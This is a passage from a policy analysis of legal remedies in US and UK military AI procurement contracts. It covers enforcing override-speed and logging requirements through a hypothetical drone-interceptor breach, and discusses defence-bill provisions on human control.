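| Withholding payment | Keeps back part of the price until later tests | Strong, if testing continues throughout the contract |
| Ordering correction | Makes the integrator repair the fault at its own expense | Good, once someone has found the fault |
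| Price reduction | Pays less for a system that falls short | Poor, because the base still has an unsafe system |
| Termination | Ends the contract and may charge the integrator the extra cost of a replacement | Weak, unless a replacement is ready |
| Exclusion from future work | Bars the integrator from new contracts for a time | Slow, but a company that lives on defence work will fear it |
| False-claims liability (US) | Recovers up to three times its loss from a knowingly untrue certificate | Good against dishonesty, but no help with honest mistakes |

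The standard inspection clause in American government contracts lets the government reject faulty goods or order their correction, but it generally loses those rights once it accepts the goods, unless the defect was hidden or the supplier committed fraud. A defect counts as hidden only if a reasonable inspection would have missed it, and a timed test could have revealed a slow override. For commercial products, the government must also act before the product changes substantially, and a supplier that updates its software every month could argue that the product has already changed. The contract should therefore treat each update as a new delivery, with its own acceptance test and share of the price.

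Compensation is a poor deterrent when breaches are rarely discovered. Suppose the integrator can save £200,000 by skipping the retests after an update, with a 5 per cent chance of being found out. Damages would have to reach £4 million to cancel the expected gain. If unannounced tests raised the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, £250,000 would be enough.

The parties can also agree in advance on a sum payable for a breach. American courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable forecast of the loss. Since 2015, English courts have enforced it unless it is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest in performance, which gives a drafter more room. A sum based on staffing costs should satisfy both tests. Suppose a faulty override forces a base into reduced defence with three extra posts, which take 15 more people to staff. At £50,000 a year each, they cost about £2,050 a day,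 which the integrator would pay until the override passed its test again.

False certificates carry a heavier penalty in the United States. The False Claims Act covers companies that claim federal money by making false statements knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. This can help expose hidden safety breaches, because an engineer at the software firm may know about a skipped test that no air force inspector could detect.

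A cybersecurity case shows how this works. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant calculated the true score as −142, but the company did not correct its report for almost a year. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The air force could give itself similar grounds to act against false reporting by requiring each invoice to come with a signed certificate listing every model change and failed test.

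The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that full payment by a government that knows about a breach is strong evidence that the breach was not material. An air force that knows the override is slow and keeps paying without protest may therefore weaken its own case.

### How a government specification can protect the supplier

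A precise requirement helps the air force to prove a breach, but it can also protect the supplier from people whom its product injures. In 1983 a US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so the pressure of the water held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

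- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not

The Court reasoned that military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, which federal law leaves to the government. If juries could make contractors pay for those choices, contractors would add the cost to their prices. The defence doesn't affect the air force's own contract claims. But American service members generally can't sue their government over service-related injuries, so when the defence succeeds, they may have nobody to sue.

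Off-the-shelf AI does not easily meet the first condition. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government then has no particular interest in which way the hatch opens, so the manufacturer gets no protection. Buying a base AI model on a standard licence looks like a similar purchase. A federal appeals court added in 1989 that a government rubber stamp does not count as approval. If air force engineers had examined the training images and accepted that few showed helicopters at dusk, the integrator would have a much better defence. Such scrutiny should make the system safer, but it can also make an injured pilot's claim harder to win.

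Error rates complicate the second condition. If the contract allows one false cue per 1,000 passes by crewed aircraft, a single wrong launch doesn't prove that the system failed to conform. The victim would have to show that the true rate was higher, which takes thousands of records that the air force may have classified. By contrast, a single slow response in the specified conditions is enough to breach the half-second limit on the override.

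The warning condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, but no reason to look for others. For example, a company that never tests its detector in fog won't have any test failures in fog to report. The contract therefore has to require the tests.

The government can also lose a claim because of its own specification. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), which concerned a navy dry dock, the Supreme Court held that a builder who follows the government's design is not responsible for defects in that design. Courts distinguish design specifications from performance requirements, which state a result and leave the method to the supplier. "Block a pending launch within 0.5 seconds" is a performance requirement. If the air force instead specifies a wire from the console to the launcher, and the wire proves too slow, the integrator can say it built what the air force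 ordered. The air force should specify results wherever it can, and where it insists on a design, it should require the integrator to confirm in writing that the design can meet the performance figures.

### The supplier's remedies

When the air force breaks a limit on use, the integrator becomes the claimant. For example, the specimen restriction forbids the air force from running supervision mode while civilian aircraft have permission to enter the airspace. If the air force did so under an ordinary American contract, the integrator would submit a claim under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 to the contracting officer, who works for the buyer. If the officer rejected the claim, the integrator would have 90 days to appeal to a board or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

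The integrator normally has to keep working while a dispute is being resolved. The standard disputes clause imposes this duty for claims "arising under" the contract, which leaves some room to argue that a serious breach by the government falls outside it. A stricter version, which Pentagon rules have prescribed for purchases such as missile systems, extends the duty to any claim "relating to" the contract. An interceptor purchase could well include this version.

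Tillipman says the usual remedy is monetary and calls the system "primarily reactive, not preventive". The government can also end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work, powers an ordinary customer lacks. Tillipman argues that a supplier's right to terminate doesn't solve the problem, because it means withdrawing the technology entirely, after the forbidden use has happened.

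Money is also a poor measure of the harm from breaking a limit that a company set on principle. If the air force uses supervision mode on an afternoon when the contract forbids it and nothing goes wrong, the developer loses no revenue. A copyright claim would not stop the use either, because federal law allows only compensation when the government infringes a copyright.

The German software company Bitmanagement tried that route after the US Navy copied its 3D graphics program onto hundreds of thousands of computers without the agreed tool for counting users. It sued in 2016 for tens of millions of dollars. The courts agreed that the navy had infringed the company's copyright, but awarded $154,400, largely because few people had used the program. An appeals court upheld that sum in 2025.

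The developer in the drone example is in an even weaker position because its contract is with the software firm. Only the prime contractor can bring a claim under the 1978 act, so the developer would have to persuade the integrator to present one on its behalf. The integrator may not want to accuse its best customer.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the act. As Tillipman explains, the Pentagon's guide to these agreements allows the parties to use the act's procedures but does not require them to. The parties have only the dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies they wrote into the agreement. Courts have disagreed about which challenges to these agreements they can hear. A company that signs one should therefore settle in the agreement who decides disputes, how quickly, whether it must keep working during one, and who may see the logs.

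OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms. Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that the scope of this right depends on notice, correction and dispute provisions that OpenAI has not disclosed. She sees some value in restating the law in a contract, because OpenAI probably couldn't sue to protect other people's constitutional rights against surveillance, but it could sue over a broken promise in its own agreement.

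A supplier should therefore prefer consequences that don't require a lawsuit. In the drone contract, any breach of the mode restriction could trigger a report to the air force's safety office within 24 hours, and a second breach could bar further use of supervision mode without a senior officer's written approval. These steps make it harder for a breach to continue unnoticed, without putting the supplier in the chain of command.

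### British remedies and changes after award

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard conditions cover rejection of faulty goods, termination for serious breach, and disputes, which usually go to negotiation and then to private arbitration. English law gives a supplier no general right to suspend work because the customer has broken a term. The supplier must either carry on and claim damages or, if the breach is serious enough, end the contract. A court can't issue an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary contract case, but it can declare that the ministry is in breach, and the ministry would find such a declaration embarrassing to ignore.

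Britain has no direct counterpart to the False Claims Act or to Boyle. If a false statement persuades the ministry to sign, the ministry may be entitled to damages or to undo the contract, and deliberate lies can be a crime. Service personnel can sue the ministry for negligence, subject to an immunity for combat. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court read that immunity narrowly and let claims proceed over a British tank that had fired on another in Iraq. The soldiers' families argued that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment. A British pilot hit by the drone system's interceptor might therefore have a claim against the ministry, which would then try to recover the money from the integrator.

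In Britain, the limits on later changes that Hogan Lovells warns about are now in the Procurement Act 2023. A buyer generally can't make a substantial change to a contract without a new competition. Substantial changes include:

- lengthening or shortening the contract by more than 10 per cent
- materially changing its scope
- materially shifting its economic balance in the supplier's favour

The act allows exceptions, including changes that the original contract clearly provided for and some that defence buyers need to keep up with technology or maintain essential supplies. A weapons contract may also be exempt from these rules on national security grounds.

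This restricts remedies as well as growth. An air force that discovers in the second year that it needs a second base model may not be able to accept one as compensation for a breach if the new work changes the contract's scope. The air force should therefore list a standby model, longer log storage and extra testing as priced options in the original tender. The same act lets public buyers exclude a supplier whose past breach led to termination or damages, so if the air force forgives a breach without seeking either, later buyers may have no grounds to exclude that supplier.

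### One breach through the supply chain

Suppose the developer releases a new version of its base model under the old version's name. The software firm's update tool downloads and installs it at an air base, and nobody gives notice. The new model is larger and slows the computer that also handles the stop command, so the override now takes 1 second instead of 0.5. The log recorder on the same computer crashes, and nobody has connected its alarm.

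One evening an operator presses "stop", but the interceptor launches anyway. It damages a military helicopter and injures the pilot. Repairs cost £4 million.

| Who claims from whom | Claim | Proof | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force from integrator | The override is too slow | 300 timed commands on the same computer | The system may update itself again before anyone tests it |
| Air force from integrator | £4 million for the helicopter | The time of the operator's command | The log is missing |
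| Air force from integrator | Missing log and dead alarm | The gap in the records | The loss is hard to price |
| Integrator from software firm | Unannounced change of model | The model's fingerprint differs from the accepted one | The firm may be unable to pay |
| Software firm from developer | The same change | The same fingerprints | The standard licence allows updates and caps liability at a year's fees |
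| Pilot from integrator | Injury caused by a defective design | The override's delay and the time of the command | The missing log, and possibly the Boyle defence |

Without a direct agreement with the developer, the air force can recover only from the integrator, which is liable for a slow override whoever caused it. If the developer's fees for the year were £60,000 and the software firm has few assets, the integrator will bear most of the loss. This is partly fair, because the integrator chose to run the stop command and the recognition model on the same computer.

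The missing log matters most to the £4 million claim. If the operator pressed "stop" less than half a second before launch, even the accepted system would have been too slow. The breach caused the accident only if the command came between half a second and a full second before launch. With no record of the time, and no reason to think either half-second more likely, the air force can show only a 50 per cent chance that the breach caused the damage. Civil courts generally require more than that, so the air force could lose the claim for the helicopter even if it proved the breach beyond doubt.

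Courts won't necessarily hold the gap against the integrator. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. A crashed recorder would not qualify. The contract should therefore provide its own rule:

> If a required record is missing, the parties shall presume that it would have shown a breach and that the breach caused the loss. The supplier may disprove this with other evidence. The presumption does not apply if the buyer or enemy action caused the record to be missing.

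The supplier can protect itself cheaply by keeping a second copy of launch and command times. The air force's safety office should have noticed when the log's hashes stopped arriving, and could have told the base hours or days before the accident that the recorder was down. If the office ignored the missing hashes, the integrator has a good argument for reducing what it owes.

In an American version of the case, the Boyle defence would probably fail, because the override takes 1 second and the specification requires 0.5 seconds. The pilot would still have to prove that the delay caused the injury and, having never signed the contract, couldn't rely on its presumption. If the integrator had certified that month that no model had changed, while its own monitoring showed a new fingerprint, the government could also have a false-claims case. Investigators should isolate the computer on the first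 night, before another automatic update replaces the evidence.

### The October 2026 guidance on "truth-seeking" AI

The Pentagon already has standard wording for one kind of model behaviour. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, issued guidance on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", two principles from a 2025 executive order by President Trump. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but buyers may adapt the wording to each purchase and its level of risk. The guidance includes a form for choosing what a supplier must disclose, standard language for tenders and language for the contract.

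Under the executive order, language models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives agencies instructions for applying these principles.

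Tenaglia's stated aim is to help officials "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles, but Harper describes no penalty specific to them. The executive order does include a penalty. It calls for contracts to charge the supplier the cost of removing a model if the agency terminates for non-compliance after giving the supplier reasonable time to correct the fault. Ordinary contract remedies also apply once the wording is in a contract.

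Any of them would be hard to use, because the principles set no threshold for compliance. If a supplier challenges a termination for default, the American government has to justify it. Proving that a model is insufficiently "truth-seeking" would be much harder than proving that an override takes 1 second. Hegseth's January memo had ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a primary criterion for buying AI. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* raises the question of what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the memo gave contracting officers no method for judging objectivity. Even under a vague standard, a supplier that fears termination may change its model without waiting for a ruling.

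The guidance also faces the supply-chain problem. One of its attachments acknowledges that contractors closer to the model's developer can provide more information. An integrator three steps away may have little to disclose. The principles also may not apply to weapons at all. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the White House memo excludes models used on national security systems, which would almost certainly include the drone system.

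The air force could still adopt the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. It would choose 300 tracks on which the radar and camera disagree, and require the alert-writing model to report the disagreement every time. This interprets "truth-seeking" narrowly, but a tester could apply it, and an alert that reports the disagreement might stop an operator from approving a launch at a helicopter.

### Dependence, secrecy and staff shortages

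A remedy has little force if the buyer can't afford to use it. Suppose the air force could replace the drone system's model in seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to remove Claude. Keeping all twelve bases in reduced defence for that time would take 180 extra people and cost £5.25 million at £50,000 a year each. The integrator can work this out too, and knows that the air force will probably put up with any breach that costs less. A tested standby model strengthens every other remedy in the contract by reducing that cost.

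The government's dependence on a model also weakens the supplier's remedies. If the government would use its powers to keep the model, as it reportedly would have done with Claude, the supplier can only claim money.

Secrecy can stop a court from deciding a contract dispute. In 1991 the US Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft and demanded about $1.35 billion back from the contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. They replied that the government had withheld knowledge of stealth technology that they needed to finish the work. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that in such a case neither side could recover anything, so it left the disputed money with the contractors. The parties settled in 2014.

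If secrecy halts a case over the drone contract, the party holding the money at that point is likely to keep it. This gives the air force another reason to pay only after tests, and gives the integrator a reason to ask for an arbitrator with a security clearance.

The Pentagon is short of contracting staff, and *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the department's January strategy gives those staff more risk to manage. That is a reason to prefer remedies that take effect without an officer's decision. An overworked contracting officer may never get round to drafting a notice of default. If the contract instead makes payment due only when the override passes its monthly test, the air force is protected even if the officer does nothing, because the officer has to act for the integrator to be paid.

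### Can contracts take the place of public law?

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it can't replace legislation. Agreements between the Pentagon and individual companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. These agreements bind only the parties that sign them, and nobody debates them in public. They can also change within days, as OpenAI's surveillance terms did, without formal legal review. The government is also cutting back its general purchasing rules, so more depends on what each company negotiates.

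Competition makes this worse. Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, any limit that depends on a supplier refusing to give way will last only until a less demanding supplier has a good enough model.

Allenhöfer argues in her article for the Lieber Institute that governments can use contracts now, without waiting for new international agreements, because every purchase already influences how companies design military AI. She expects a wider effect if several large buyers adopt similar criteria, since manufacturers would then build to those criteria for all their customers. But she still considers regulation essential for durable and uniform standards. She presents procurement as both an interim measure and a lasting source of operational detail that general rules can't provide.

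The two positions are compatible, because they are strongest for different clauses. The air force wants a fast override, has the right to test it and suffers if it fails, so it has good reason to enforce that clause. A ban on domestic surveillance restricts the buyer, and the people the ban protects are not parties to the contract and may never learn of a breach. Nobody in the transaction has both the information and the motive to enforce it. Tillipman's argument is convincing for surveillance limits, but she doesn't show that a statute would set a launcher's required stopping time better than a contract would.

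### The human-control provisions in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress has considered writing some of these duties into the annual defence authorisation act, but has so far relied mainly on reporting requirements. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. The act also orders a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, but sets no performance thresholds. The duty to assess existing "major" systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year. The drone system has about 60 operators across twelve bases, so it might not qualify.

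The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027, which it approved in June, went much further. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit using the technology to:

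- launch nuclear weapons
- apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment"
- monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States

Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that an amendment by Senator Kelly would write Directive 3000.09 into law, limiting the effect of Trump's order to update it. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, but Kelly voted against it because of its overall cost.

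The House bill, which passed on 22 July, took a lighter approach in its committee version. That version would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would nonetheless have broadened the directive to cover mission planning, where an AI system might draw up a list of targets without firing anything.

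Basumallik and colleagues point out that it was unclear from the Senate draft whether the Pentagon could still waive the directive. They suggest any detailed rules should expire after one or two years, so Congress has to revisit them. That would keep the law up to date, but a weapons contract may run for ten years, so the integrator would need a clause on who pays when the rules change.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that had not yet become law. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and on research and testing have no section heading that indicates a general rule on human control. They include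 a section on standards for autonomous systems that shoot down small drones, which an American buyer of the drone system would need to read. The lack of a heading on human control is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the Senate's provisions, because the main AI rules in the 2026 act were in later titles.

Whatever Congress enacts, the US Air Force should write supervision, intervention and record-keeping requirements into its contract with the integrator, because the Senate committee's provisions, like Directive 3000.09, would bind only the Pentagon.
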